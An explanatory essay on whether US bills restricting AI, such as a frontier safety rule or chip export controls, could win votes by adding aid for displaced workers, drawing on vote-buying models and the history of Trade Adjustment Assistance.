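# Compensation for displaced workers in bills that restrict AI: what trade adjustment assistance and other bundled laws show

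## What a side payment is, and whom an AI rule would harm

Legislators who want to pass a contested law sometimes add payments for people who expect to lose from it. The best-documented American case is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme of retraining, income support and other help for workers who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. Congress created it in 1962, in the same act that gave President Kennedy new power to cut tariffs. It renewed the programme alongside several later trade bills and let it close to new workers in 2022.

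Supporters of restricting artificial intelligence could try the same thing, with a bill that combines safety rules for AI developers, or controls on selling AI chips abroad, with money for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Legislators who would not vote for the restriction alone might vote for the package. How much supporters can learn from the trade record depends on whom an AI rule would harm, and those people are mostly not the workers who would get the money.

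In political science, a side payment is a benefit given to a group so that the group, or its representatives, will accept a policy it would otherwise oppose. Mayer (1992), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, used the idea to explain how groups within a country bargain over international agreements. An agreement may benefit the nation as a whole but harm particular factions, which often have the power to block it. Chen and Zápal (2019), who model vote buying in legislatures, distinguish up-front payments from promises of later transfers. Worker aid is nearly always a promise, because workers lose their jobs, apply for aid and collect it, if they collect it at all, years after legislators vote.

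Lawmakers sometimes compensate people a law harms for reasons other than winning votes. The Congressional Research Service (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy*, sorts the original case for TAA into efficiency (idle workers return to work sooner), equity (society as a whole shares the cost of freer trade) and political pragmatism (the aid reduces opposition). Only the pragmatic argument gives a reason to tie the aid to a particular bill. A legislator who cared only about equity would pay the workers whether or not the trade bill needed more votes.

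A bundle is a rule and a side payment joined politically, in one bill or in several that leaders move together. In October 2011, for instance, Congress passed three trade agreements and a renewal of TAA on the same day, as four bills. An omnibus bill joins many measures, often from unrelated fields, so that members vote on all of them at once. *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001) describes the usual design as a nucleus with wide support, to which leaders attach measures that would probably fail alone. A must-pass bill is one that everybody expects Congress to enact every year or by a deadline, such as the annual defence bill or the money bills that keep the government running. Such bills often attract unrelated provisions, called riders (Senate glossary, "must pass" bill).

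Side payments and omnibus attachments work in nearly opposite ways. A side payment can change a member's vote only if the member knows about it, and it works better if voters at home know too. An attachment passes, on Krutz's account, because debate focuses on the bill's main provisions and few members look at the rest. He quotes Senator Robert Byrd on the spending package of October 1998: "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." A fund for displaced workers deep inside a defence bill could therefore become law without persuading anyone to support the bill. An AI rule could pass the same way, with no side payment.

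Any bundle can be judged on passage (whether Congress enacts it), durability (whether it survives later Congresses) and delivery (whether the promised money reaches the workers). A later Congress may keep the rule and drop the payment, or the reverse, because nothing obliges it to keep both. The 1962 act passed with labour's support and its tariff cuts went ahead, but the Congressional Research Service found that none of the 18 petitions for aid succeeded from 1963 to 1969.

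### How Congress votes on a bundle

Most bills go first to a committee, and a bundle may go to several. In the House, the Speaker refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, and each may work only on its own part. A House bill that joined duties on AI developers to income support for laid-off workers might need both the Energy and Commerce Committee, for the duties, and the Ways and Means Committee, which handles trade adjustment assistance. The Senate usually sends the whole bill to the committee whose subject predominates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Chairs choose which bills get attention, so adding a payment can mean that sponsors need another chair's support. Bills that clear committee can also stall. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including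 one requiring incident reports and outside audits from advanced AI developers, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Before considering a major bill, the House normally adopts a special rule, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the bill's text, the time for debate and the amendments members may offer. The majority party holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats, and its leaders use special rules to decide what members vote on together. *Special Rules in the House of Representatives* (Oleszek 2024) gives the example of an aviation package in which the Rules Committee merged bills from three committees into a single text, which the special rule automatically made the starting point for debate.

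Leaders can also hold separate votes on a side payment and the policy it accompanies. In June 2015 the House voted on a trade bill in two parts, TAA and the president's authority to negotiate, and both had to pass. Worker aid was by then a precondition for Democratic support of trade deals, according to Fortune (2015). But opponents of the trade policy saw that defeating the aid would bring down the whole bill, and the aid lost by 126 to 302 with only 40 Democrats in favour, Agri-Pulse (2015) reported. When a payment gets its own vote, the recipients' allies can vote it down to block the bill it was meant to help pass.

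Senate leaders have no equivalent of the special rule. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass, but ending debate through a procedure called cloture takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes. In practice, the Senate often needs the same 60 votes to take a bill up. A side payment adds no votes if it only pleases senators who would have voted yes anyway, so it has to win over those near the sixtieth vote, who in most Congresses include some members of the minority party.

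Senate procedure makes bundling easier in one respect. Until cloture, senators can usually offer amendments on any subject, so one could propose a worker fund during debate on a chip bill. House amendments must normally concern the subject of the bill unless the special rule for debating it waives that requirement. Even if a payment wins over the sixtieth senator, the House must pass identical text, and a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber to override.

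A payment enacted in law may still go unfunded. An authorization permits a programme to exist and to spend, but the Congressional Research Service stresses in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* that it provides no funding by itself. The funds come from an appropriation. For discretionary programmes, the yearly appropriations process determines how much money is provided, "if at all", in the words of the same office's *Overview of Funding Mechanisms in the Federal Budget Process*. The authorizing law itself controls mandatory spending, so no yearly vote on the amount is necessary.

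House rules add to the difficulty. Oleszek notes that only the Appropriations Committee may report a bill containing appropriations, unless a special rule waives the restriction. The committee that writes an AI safety bill can therefore impose binding duties on developers, but unless it makes the spending on workers mandatory, it can only authorize that spending, not provide the money. Enforcing the duties also depends partly on funding, since a regulator without a budget can do very little.

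### Where the trade analogy turns round

TAA pays people whom the accompanying policy harms. If Congress lowers a tariff and a factory loses its orders to imports, its workers qualify for help. The bill's sponsors hope this aid will win over the workers' unions and representatives, who would otherwise oppose the bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters also presented TAA as an alternative to import restrictions. Workers would accept more foreign competition in exchange for aid.

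An AI safety rule or a chip export control restricts a technology instead of opening a market. It mainly harms AI developers, chip makers and their investors, along with some of the workers who would have built the data centres or made the chips. A paralegal whose firm replaces her with software is harmed by the technology, not by the rule, which may help her if it slows the technology down. She is like a steelworker when Congress raises the tariff on steel, and nobody proposes to compensate steelworkers for that.

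The closest AI equivalent of TAA would be a bill that clears the way for AI, for example through preemption (federal law displacing state laws on the same subject), and pays the workers who lose their jobs as a result. TAA is therefore a better precedent for a permissive AI bill than for a restrictive one. A union that wants aid for workers could reasonably accept it from supporters of either kind of bill.

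Part of the analogy still holds, because a worker programme faces the same committees, the same yearly fight for money, and the same problem of deciding who qualifies, whatever bill it belongs to. Sceptics of TAA argued early on that officials could measure injury from tariff cuts only inexactly, and that it was unfair to help workers hurt by trade while ignoring those hurt by other economic changes. Both complaints apply to a programme for workers displaced by AI, and the measurement problem may be worse, because imports are at least counted at the border. The trade record is therefore a better guide to how well such a programme would deliver aid than to whether the bill containing it would pass.

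A side payment can compensate the people a rule harms, so that they stop fighting it, or it can recruit allies by funding something else they want. In an AI bill, help with jobs can win over legislators and groups who would otherwise have ignored the rule or given it low priority. Recruiting allies this way is closer to logrolling, in which legislators trade support on issues that matter more to some of them than to others, than to compensation. Retraining grants for paralegals may win their union's support, but the grants don't reduce what the rule costs an AI company, so the company will lobby as hard as before.

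### A frontier AI rule: the SAFE AI Act

A frontier AI rule is a legal duty on developers of the most capable AI models, such as a duty to undergo audits, report incidents or limit releases. The strictest version before Congress in December 2026 is a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models.

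The developers and their investors lose most from such a law. If the bounds on inputs held down computing power, electricians and construction workers would also lose data centre jobs. They most resemble TAA's import-hit workers, because they would lose work as a result of a federal rule. Compensating them would mean wage support or other building projects, and it might win over members of Congress whose states have large data centres under construction. It is harder to picture compensating the developers with cash. They would probably value preemption more, meaning a single federal rule in place of many state ones, but neither the SAFE draft nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws.

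Recruitment would mean adding aid for workers whom AI displaces. Their stake in the rule is uncertain. Tests for dangerous capabilities might not affect ordinary office software, in which case jobs would disappear at the same rate as before. Only the limits on the pace of development would be likely to slow displacement much.

The aid also might not win the votes the sponsors need. The draft has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, its rivals have no formal Republican backer, and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The missing votes are those of Senate Republicans. Worker aid has historically been a Democratic demand that many Republicans resisted, from the House debate of 1962 onwards, so it could please members who already support the rule and put off those the sponsors need. Some Republicans do want AI legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol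 Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2026 to press congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. But a senator who is already asking for a vote hardly needs the aid as an incentive. The aid would have to persuade colleagues who worry about jobs and have no settled view on AI safety, and it is unclear how many of them there are.

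### A chip export control

A law requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers would mainly harm Nvidia, the largest seller of such chips, followed by its shareholders and suppliers. Some workers would lose too, but Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, mainly in Taiwan, to make them, so many of those workers have no representative in Congress. The domestic loss would fall on a few companies, whereas an import surge can close factories in dozens of congressional districts.

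American chip workers who lost their jobs because of export controls would have the best claim to aid on TAA's own logic. David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, first brought the idea before a federal commission in 1953, arguing that "unemployment caused by government action" deserved the government's particular concern. Refusing an export licence is government action. Economists who criticised the commission's report preferred policies that addressed economic dislocation in general, and on their view a chip worker and a paralegal who lost their jobs should get the same help. Compensation for the companies might take the form of subsidies or government purchases, which might reduce opposition from members of Congress whose states have chip plants.

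In a bill that restricts chip exports, aid to workers displaced by AI would serve only to win votes, because export controls do not slow the use of AI at home. They could even speed it up a little by leaving more chips for American buyers. The workers gain nothing from the rule itself, so a member of Congress who voted for the bill for their sake would be voting for the aid and tolerating the rule.

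Sponsors may not need the payment, however. In *Side-payments versus security cards*, Friman (1993) argued that policymakers who face domestic resistance to an international economic agreement can offer material compensation or redefine the issue, for instance as one of national security. He argued that the choice depends on the strength of the external threat and on domestic resistance to paying compensation. On chips, both factors seem to favour the security argument. Hashim and colleagues report that at hearings in December 2026 members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Few of those members would want to defend a payment to Nvidia to their constituents.

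## Why a bundle can win a vote and why the promise can then be broken

If a policy's gains exceed its losses, the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Nicholas Kaldor made this argument in 1939 and John Hicks soon refined it, as Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023) recount in *Buy-in for Buyouts*. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on grain. The government could have taxed the people who bought cheaper bread and paid the landowners who lost from free trade. Kaldor thought that whether it should do so was a "political" matter on which economists had little to say. Hicks observed that governments usually skipped the payment, and that progress had therefore "accumulated a roll of victims".

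On this principle, if a policy's gains exceed its losses, the people who gain can always compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. But a sponsor has to work out which legislators to persuade, and the people who gain need a reason to keep paying once the policy is in place.

### Whose votes to buy

A sponsor who is a few votes short doesn't have to compensate everyone. Snyder's *On Buying Legislatures* (1991) models lobbyists who can offer each legislator a different price, and finds that they pay most to legislators who are slightly opposed to the bill, because strong supporters vote yes anyway and strong opponents cost too much. The payment need not relate to the bill. According to Chen and Zápal, President Lyndon Johnson won the support of Charles Halleck, an Indiana Republican, for the Civil Rights Act by offering him a NASA research facility at Purdue University.

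In Chen and Zápal's model, the price of a vote can fall almost to zero. A leader approaches opposed members one at a time and promises each a transfer if the bill comes to a vote. Suppose she needs two votes out of three, the members would lose 1, 2 and 3 from the bill, and she would gain 10. If the first member refuses, she can buy the other two votes, so the bill passes anyway and he bears his loss with no transfer. Each member she approaches therefore accepts almost any offer. If she would gain only 3.5, she has to start with the most opposed member, because if he refuses she can still buy the other two votes for 3. If she started with the middle member and he refused, the other two votes would cost 4, more than she would gain, so he could hold out for a transfer equal to his full loss.

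This result assumes that members of Congress care only about whether the bill passes. But they also have to defend their votes at home, so they will probably want a payment large enough to show voters.

Votes cost more when an opponent is also paying for them. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder 1996) showed that a larger coalition can then be cheaper than a bare majority, if the opponent always gets a last chance to break it up. Most earlier models had implied that a buyer should pay only for a bare majority. Suppose a bill needs 60 of 100 senators, all of them indifferent to it, and an industry will spend up to $10 million to defeat it. (The money stands for anything senators value, such as projects in their states.) If the sponsor pays 60 senators, the industry needs to turn only one and can offer that one the whole $10 million, so the sponsor has to promise each of them about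 $10 million, or $600 million in total. If she pays 70 senators, the industry must turn 11 and can offer each about $0.9 million, so she can hold her coalition for about $64 million. Paying all 100 would cost only about $24 million. If senators dislike the bill, each extra one is harder to recruit, and the cheapest coalition may be smaller than the whole chamber.

The political scientist Jeffrey Banks later found a counterexample to one of the paper's propositions. Groseclose and Snyder acknowledged the error in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and fixed the proposition by assuming that the winning buyer does not pay every member of her coalition.

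Legislators can also trade votes. Suppose one member wants an AI rule worth 5 to her constituents, and a second wants a worker fund worth 5 to his. Each measure would leave the other member's constituents worse off by 1 and a third member's worse off by 5. Voted on separately, each measure loses two to one. Combined in a single bill, they pass two to one, although each does more harm than good and together they leave the three constituencies worse off by 2.

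Putting both halves in one bill also protects the deal. If Congress voted on them one after the other, a member who got her measure first could then vote against the second. A single vote prevents this, but the protection lasts only until a later Congress considers the halves separately.

### Why voters reject a reform that most would gain from

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, asked why governments so often pass up reforms that would raise total income. Their answer is that this can happen simply because people can't tell in advance whether they themselves will gain or lose, even without a powerful lobby or irrational voters.

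Their example, scaled to 100 voters, has 40 people working in a sector that a trade reform will help and 60 in a sector it will hurt. Everyone who ends up in the growing sector gains 0.2, and everyone who ends up in the shrinking one loses 0.2. Twenty of the 60 will move to the growing sector, but nobody knows which 20. After the reform, 60 people are better off and 40 are worse off, for a net gain of 4. But before the vote, each of the 60 expects (20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60, a loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote no.

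The original example has no side payment. If one were added, each of the 40 people who end up losing would get slightly more than 0.15, and each of the 60 who end up gaining would pay a levy of about 0.1 to fund it.

| Voters | Reform alone | Reform with payment | After the winners repeal the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 already in the growing sector | +0.2 each | +0.1 each | +0.2 each |
| 20 who move into it | +0.2 each | +0.1 each | +0.2 each |
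| 40 who stay in the shrinking sector | −0.2 each | −0.05 each | −0.2 each |
| What each of the 60 uncertain workers expects | −0.067 | just above 0 | −0.067 |

With the payment, the reform wins unanimously. The uncertain workers vote for it because the payment insures them against a loss any of them might face. At this payment level they expect to gain very little, and nearly all of the net gain goes to the 40 people who were safe from the start.

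The compensation programme is an expensive way to win the vote. The reform needs the votes of only 11 of the 60 uncertain workers, and a sponsor who could pay them individually would owe each a little over 0.067, or about 0.73 in all. The programme costs 6. Leaders can buy votes one at a time inside a legislature, but a public programme has to set a rule for who qualifies, so it pays many people whose votes the sponsor did not need.

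### Why the winners stop paying

After the reform the 60 winners know who they are, and they are a majority. They can keep the reform and repeal the levy, which raises each one's gain from 0.1 to 0.2. The 20 who moved sectors have as much reason to do this as anyone, although they voted for the bill only because of the insurance. If the uncertain workers foresee the repeal, they will disregard the promise and the reform will fail again. Fernandez and Rodrik wrote in their closing remarks that such a scheme might be "time-inconsistent", meaning that the majority after the reform may have an incentive to renege, and left the question to later work. Some evidence suggests that real voters think this way. In survey experiments on buying out the coal and tax-preparation industries, Arel-Bundock and Pelc found that the people keenest on a reform were more likely to favour ending the compensation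 once the reform had passed.

According to *Political Economy of Reform* (2008), a blog post that surveys this literature, Jain and Mukand's *Redistributive Promises and the Adoption of Economic Reform* (2003) showed that if voters decide on compensation after the reform, a reform that raises total income can pass despite the uncertainty, but a reform that benefits a majority still cannot. A second example from Fernandez and Rodrik helps show why. This time 90 of 100 voters work in the shrinking sector, and 20 of them will move. The 30 eventual winners gain 0.3 each and the 70 losers lose 0.067 each. Each of the 90 expects to gain 0.015, so everyone votes yes, and then 70 people discover that they have lost. They could repeal the reform, but the gains total 9 and the losses only about 4.7, so they do better by keeping it and taxing the winners. Compensation is safe here because the 70 people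 who receive it are a majority and can vote to keep it.

Workers who lose their jobs to imports or software are normally a small minority, so they can't protect their aid in this way. That might change if AI displaced a very large share of the workforce, but aid would then cost far more.

Doubts about future compensation can also stop a reform halfway. *Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand 2013) models a reform in two stages. Workers who did not gain from the first stage support the second partly because they expect compensation, but they can be sure of getting it only while they hold political control. A successful first stage creates many winners, who may take control and stop paying. Early success can therefore reduce support for continuing. Support can fall further if the government is good at collecting money from winners, because the workers who did not gain then have more compensation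 to lose if they lose control. The paper offers this as an explanation for why reforms in Peru and Argentina met growing opposition while wages and output were rising.

Governments sometimes have the reverse problem and can't stop paying. In Dixit and Londregan (1995), *Redistributive Politics and Economic Efficiency*, politicians compensate the losers from trade or new technology by propping up declining industries when it would be more efficient to help people leave them. Efficiency requires that people who stay in a failing industry bear the cost of staying. But politicians distribute money according to people's political characteristics, which differ from the characteristics that markets reward. Dixit and Londregan identify circumstances in which politicians want to please the people who stay, so a threat to cut them off isn't believable.

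Aid that helps people leave an industry weakens their political influence. *The Political Economy of Declining Industries*, a study of why tariffs persist, describes owners who can either adjust to foreign competition or lobby for protection. In that model, owners who adjust now lobby less later, so a high tariff, which discourages adjustment, leads to a high tariff in the next period. By the same reasoning, a subsidy that keeps steelworkers in a steel town keeps their lobby together, but successful retraining scatters workers across other industries, where few of them have any reason to defend the programme.

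Groups that expect to lose political power as well as income are the hardest to buy off. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why a group strong enough to block a new technology would not let it in and tax the proceeds. In their model, a monopolist who controls the government decides whether to block a better-equipped rival. Suppose he earns 10 from holding power and 4 in profits from the old technology, blocking costs him 1, and he could raise 6 by taxing the rival. If his power is secure either way, blocking gives him 13 and allowing the rival gives him 16, so he allows it. If letting the rival in would halve his chance of keeping power, allowing it is worth only 8, so he blocks. An offer of compensation would not persuade him, because he would no longer have the power to collect it.

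Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why landed elites in Britain and Germany put up with industrialisation while those in Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted it. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway track and the Russian empire had 501 km. They call their explanation of the elites' behaviour speculative. A later version, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), adds that elites are unlikely to block change when they face strong political competition or when they are so entrenched that nothing threatens them.

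A union that expects to lose members as its industry shrinks is in a similar position. It may be strong enough to win a promise of aid this year but too weak to defend it in ten years. If its leaders expect this, they have good reason to oppose the bill whatever aid it contains.

### What can keep a promise alive

The models with the bleakest results mostly assume that the losers bargain once. Claussen (2003), in *Four Essays on the Political Economy of Economic Reform*, added compensation to Fernandez and Rodrik's example and let people vote every period on whether to continue the reform. The losers start as a majority that shrinks as more people become winners. While they have a majority, they can threaten to reverse the reform, so the winners pay them every period. The payment declines for most of the transition, then jumps in the last period of the losers' majority because they know they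 will get nothing afterwards. In his numerical example, where a loser loses 100 per period, each collects about 42 in the ninth period, about 221 in the tenth, and nothing after that.

In Claussen's account, the losers don't have to trust anybody, because they can undo the reform until they have been paid in full. He warns reformers who want to make their policies hard to reverse that the losers will then demand more money at the start, because their position will be weaker later. If the winners can't raise the money in time, the reform fails.

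Recipients who have no majority need another way to punish a broken promise. In some models of repeated bargaining, players demand less than they could take because taking more would provoke a punishment that hurts everybody. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) discusses several of these models and rules out such wasteful punishments in its own. The restriction matters in politics too, because a threat won't deter anyone if the people making it wouldn't carry it out. Legislators who represent the recipients could refuse to vote for the next bill that the winners want. The winners will keep paying if they expect to need those votes again soon, for something worth more to them than the levy. Trade policy gave supporters of worker aid several chances to withhold their votes, because presidents kept returning to Congress with new trade bills, but a permanent AI statute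 would give them fewer.

The winners may also have their own reasons to keep paying. Claussen's example is a type of European labour reform that made new employees easier to dismiss but left existing employees' protection unchanged. Earlier researchers had expected the new employees to remove the others' protection as soon as they had the votes. Claussen argues that the new employees would not do this if they understood that more dismissals raise unemployment and therefore taxes.

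The most direct solution is to pay before the vote. Chen and Zápal find that the leader does better with up-front payments than with promises, even though she can't recover the payments and some members cost her more. Each vote she secures with a promise adds to what she will owe if the bill goes ahead, which makes her less willing to buy the remaining votes. Up-front payments don't have this effect because she has already spent the money. She has to pay full price to members whose refusal would sink the bill, but once enough of them have accepted, she can get the rest for almost nothing.

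Prepayment also protects the recipients, because later voters can't easily take back money that people have already received. It suits a legislator who wants a project in his state or a company that can identify its losses, but it suits displaced workers badly because nobody knows who they will be when Congress votes. Congress can set money aside for them in advance, but how well that binds a later Congress depends on the legal form of the fund.

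Reforms can also gain supporters after they pass. Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, showed that Fernandez and Rodrik's full trade model, unlike their simple example, does not always favour the status quo. Some workers would have voted against the reform had they known their full cost of changing sector. Instead, they pay part of that cost before they learn the rest, switch, and then vote to keep the reform. Their votes help preserve the reform but not the compensation, which these workers would now be paying for.

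### When the payment goes to allies

In all of these compensation models, the reform harms the people who get the money. In a bill that restricts AI, the restriction is not what displaced the workers who get aid, so several of the models' results change.

The compensation principle doesn't apply when the payment doesn't go to those who lose from the law. If a chip export control cost Nvidia 8 and benefited everyone else by 12, paying Nvidia 8 would leave nobody worse off, but paying the same money to displaced workers would not cover Nvidia's loss.

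The vote-buying models carry over more easily, because in them a legislator weighs the payment against the bill, and it doesn't matter why the payment is attractive. But paying opponents affects the price of a coalition differently from paying allies. In the Senate example, a 70-vote coalition costs about 6.4 times what the industry will spend to break it. Compensating the industry could reduce that spending, and if it fell by half, the coalition would cost $32 million instead of $64 million. Worker aid doesn't change the industry's budget, but it can still help by making indifferent senators mild supporters, whom the industry would have to pay more to win over.

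The insurance argument applies to AI rules in altered form. Suppose 20 of 60 workers will lose their jobs to AI whatever Congress does. A bill would impose an AI rule that costs each of the 60 workers 0.01 in higher prices, and it promises 0.15 to each worker who loses a job. Nobody knows who the 20 will be, so the promise is worth 0.05 to each worker, more than the rule costs, and all 60 support the bill. If they expect Congress to cancel the aid, they oppose it. Because the rule doesn't cause the job losses, the workers need the insurance whether or not the rule passes, and the same fund would be worth as much to them in a bill that overrides state AI laws.

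Who would break the promise depends on who pays for it. In the trade example, the payers like the reform, so they keep it and repeal the levy. If a levy on AI developers funded the worker aid, the developers would dislike both the levy and the AI restriction and would probably lobby against both. If general taxes funded the aid, few taxpayers would notice the cost, and the aid would be more likely to lapse because nobody pushed to renew it.

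A broken promise would also do less damage to an AI rule than to a trade reform. Workers harmed by a tariff cut who then lose their aid have an obvious reason to want the tariff back. Workers displaced by AI who lose their aid gain nothing from repealing an AI safety rule, and repeal might speed up the automation that cost them their jobs. This makes the rule more secure but gives the workers less leverage to keep their aid. The losers in Claussen's account get paid because they would reverse the reform if the money stopped, and workers displaced by AI could not credibly make that threat.

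## Worker aid in American trade bills, 1962 to 2026

Each time a president asked Congress for new trade powers, the unions' allies could hold out for worker aid. It is hard to tell how often the aid changed the outcome, because nobody can rerun a vote without it. The House came close twice, when it voted on the same negotiating power with and without worker aid, within eight months in 2001 and 2002 and within a week in June 2015. For other bills, the clues are the vote margin, who objected to the aid, and whether Congress passed similar trade laws without it.

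### From a union proposal to the 1962 act

From 1934, Congress gave presidents the power to cut tariffs by agreement with other countries, usually for a few years at a time. By the early 1950s, industries that feared imports had two protections. An escape clause let the government restore a tariff when imports damaged a domestic industry. The federal Tariff Commission also set a "peril point", the level below which a tariff could not fall without harming domestic producers.

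In 1953 the steelworkers' president called instead for temporary technical and financial aid to companies, towns and workers facing import competition. The commission that heard him thought the idea had merit in theory but rejected it as too narrow, because it would help only people hurt by tariff cuts. Senator John F. Kennedy included a version in a 1954 bill. The next year Senator Hubert Humphrey offered the same text as an amendment to the bill extending the president's tariff power, an early attempt to tie aid to that power. Congress renewed the tariff power several times in the 1950s but enacted none of the aid bills.

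So trade bills could pass without aid, but they were modest. The Congressional Research Service attributes the shorter renewals and smaller tariff cuts of the Eisenhower years to domestic pressure. As president, Kennedy wanted much more authority to cut tariffs, mainly to bargain with the new European Economic Community.

The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 gave President Kennedy unusually broad power to cut tariffs and abolished the peril point. It also created an aid programme that offered workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and moving allowances, and offered firms loans, technical help and tax relief. The aid was the most controversial part of the bill. Many House Republicans and some conservative Democrats objected to special treatment for people hurt by tariff cuts and asked for a separate vote on it. Leaders refused and brought the bill up under a closed rule, which bars amendments,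 so members had to accept the aid with the tariff cuts or reject both. The House passed the bill by more than two to one, although most Republicans voted no. The Senate rejected attempts to delete or weaken the aid and passed the bill by 78 to 8.

The argument that the bill needed the aid is that it won the unions' support without new import restrictions. Historians of trade policy often credit the aid with making possible the Kennedy Round, the multilateral tariff cuts that followed. But the bill passed by margins wide enough to survive many defections, and the House opponents who attacked the aid might have found the bill easier to accept without it. The experience of the 1950s suggests that Congress would have passed some tariff bill in 1962 even without the aid, though probably a weaker one.

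### No successful petition, 1963 to 1969

To get help under the 1962 act, a group of workers had to show the Tariff Commission that a rise in competing imports was "caused in major part" by an American tariff cut, and that those imports were the major cause of their injury. "Major" meant more important than all other causes combined. Suppose a shoe factory closed because of imports, and tariff cuts explained 40 per cent of the rise in imports while lower foreign wages and cheaper shipping explained the rest. The workers would not qualify, even though they had lost their jobs because of imports, since tariff cuts explained less than half of the rise.

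Applicants also had to pay for a case that took months. The 18 petitions that failed between 1963 and 1969 came from six groups of workers and twelve industries. The commission became more lenient in the early 1970s, but it still approved only a fraction of petitions.

By then the unions had turned against the bargain. In 1971 the United States ran its first trade deficit since the nineteenth century. In 1972 leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, told a House subcommittee that they opposed both the programme and freer trade.

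Rising imports, as well as the failed petitions, contributed to the change, and unions in exposed industries might have turned protectionist even if the aid had worked. The Congressional Research Service says only that the petitions' failure added to labour's concerns. But that failure removed the unions' main reason for accepting the next trade bill, and it left the programme's supporters in Congress with few results to cite after ten years.

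### The 1974 act

President Nixon needed new authority for the Tokyo Round, the next multilateral trade talks. In his draft bill, he acknowledged that the existing worker aid had failed and proposed to shrink it drastically. Both chambers of Congress restored all the benefits and added more.

The Trade Act of 1974 replaced the old test with a much easier one. Workers had to show that many of them had lost their jobs, that their firm's sales had fallen, that imports had risen, and that the imports had "contributed importantly" to the decline. They no longer had to trace the imports to a tariff cut, so the shoe workers would have qualified. Congress moved decisions on workers' petitions from the Tariff Commission to the Labor Department and gave the department a 60-day deadline. It also added a programme for communities and extra help for older workers.

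The same act created what later became trade promotion authority (TPA), known for years as fast track. Under this procedure, the president negotiates a trade agreement and Congress then approves or rejects it without amendments. The House passed its version of the bill by 272 to 140 in December 1973, and the Senate passed its own by 77 to 4 a year later.

Members who restored aid that the president wanted to cut presumably thought it worth having, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many accounts credit the 1974 provisions, like those of 1962, with securing support for the trade talks. But the AFL-CIO had already rejected the programme, so the aid can't have won its support, and the bill hardly needed more votes in the Senate. The trade bill may have helped the aid more than the reverse. Members had introduced many bills to repair the programme since the 1960s, but Congress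 passed none of them until it could include the repairs in a major trade bill.

The 1974 act also weakened the programme by giving it an end date, September 1982, which the 1962 law had not done. After that date, supporters had to find a bill to renew the aid every few years.

### Renewal through budget bills, 1979 to 1999

In 1979 Congress approved the results of the Tokyo Round by 395 to 7 in the House and 90 to 4 in the Senate. The bill did not extend TAA, and a separate bill to extend and enlarge the programme passed the House but stalled in the Senate. A major trade law thus passed easily without new aid, though members knew that the existing programme had three more years to run.

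Then the programme's cost rose sharply. An oil shock and a recession pushed buyers from large American cars to small Japanese ones, and large numbers of laid-off car workers qualified for TAA. President Carter generally supported the programme but worried about the expense. Critics could also cite a report from Congress's audit office, which found that the programme mostly paid people extra benefits and did little to help them change jobs. In 1981, under President Reagan, Congress cut $2.6 billion from the programme in a budget bill, lowering benefits and tightening eligibility. By 1983 Reagan wanted to abolish the programme, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, also wanted to end it.

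Congress kept it alive through whatever bill was available:

| Year | Law that renewed the aid | Aid then ran until |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Budget reconciliation | September 1983 |
| 1983 | Amendments to a law on the international coffee agreement | September 1985 |
| 1984 | Deficit reduction | November 1985 |
| 1985 | Emergency extension | December 1985 |
| 1986, after a lapse of about three months | Deficit reduction | September 1991 |
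| 1988 | Omnibus trade act | September 1993 |
| 1993 | Budget reconciliation | September 1998 |
| 1998 | Appropriations for the District of Columbia | June 1999 |
| 1999 | Consolidated appropriations | September 2001 |

Only the 1988 law was a major trade bill. It also changed the programme's purpose. Workers had to enter training to receive cash, according to Guth and Lee's *A Brief History of the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance Program for Workers* (2017). The 1986 renewal was the longest of the series, but it ended loans and loan guarantees to firms.

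These renewals are weak evidence on whether aid helps a trade bill pass, since most of them had no trade bill attached, but they do show that the programme could last without one. High unemployment gave members of Congress a reason to keep it. Without a trade bill, though, its supporters had no votes on trade to bargain with, and they accepted cuts to get the programme extended.

### NAFTA and the 2002 act

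The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), with Canada and Mexico, brought worker aid back into trade politics. President Clinton inherited the agreement and set conditions before asking Congress to approve it, including a separate programme, NAFTA-TAA, for workers who lost their jobs because of imports from the two countries or because their employer moved production there. NAFTA-TAA is the only TAA programme that Congress has put inside a bill implementing a trade agreement. The House approved NAFTA by 234 to 200 in November 1993 and the Senate by 61 to 38.

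With that House margin, 17 members changing sides would have defeated the agreement, so almost any concession might have been decisive, and the aid was one of many. Representative Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat who opposed NAFTA, recalled in 2015 that its backers had even protected the corn broom industry to win over wavering members. Congress had also renewed the main TAA programme four months earlier in a budget bill, so workers would have had some help without the new programme. The aid may have reassured a few undecided Democrats, but its effect on the vote cannot be separated from that of the other deals.

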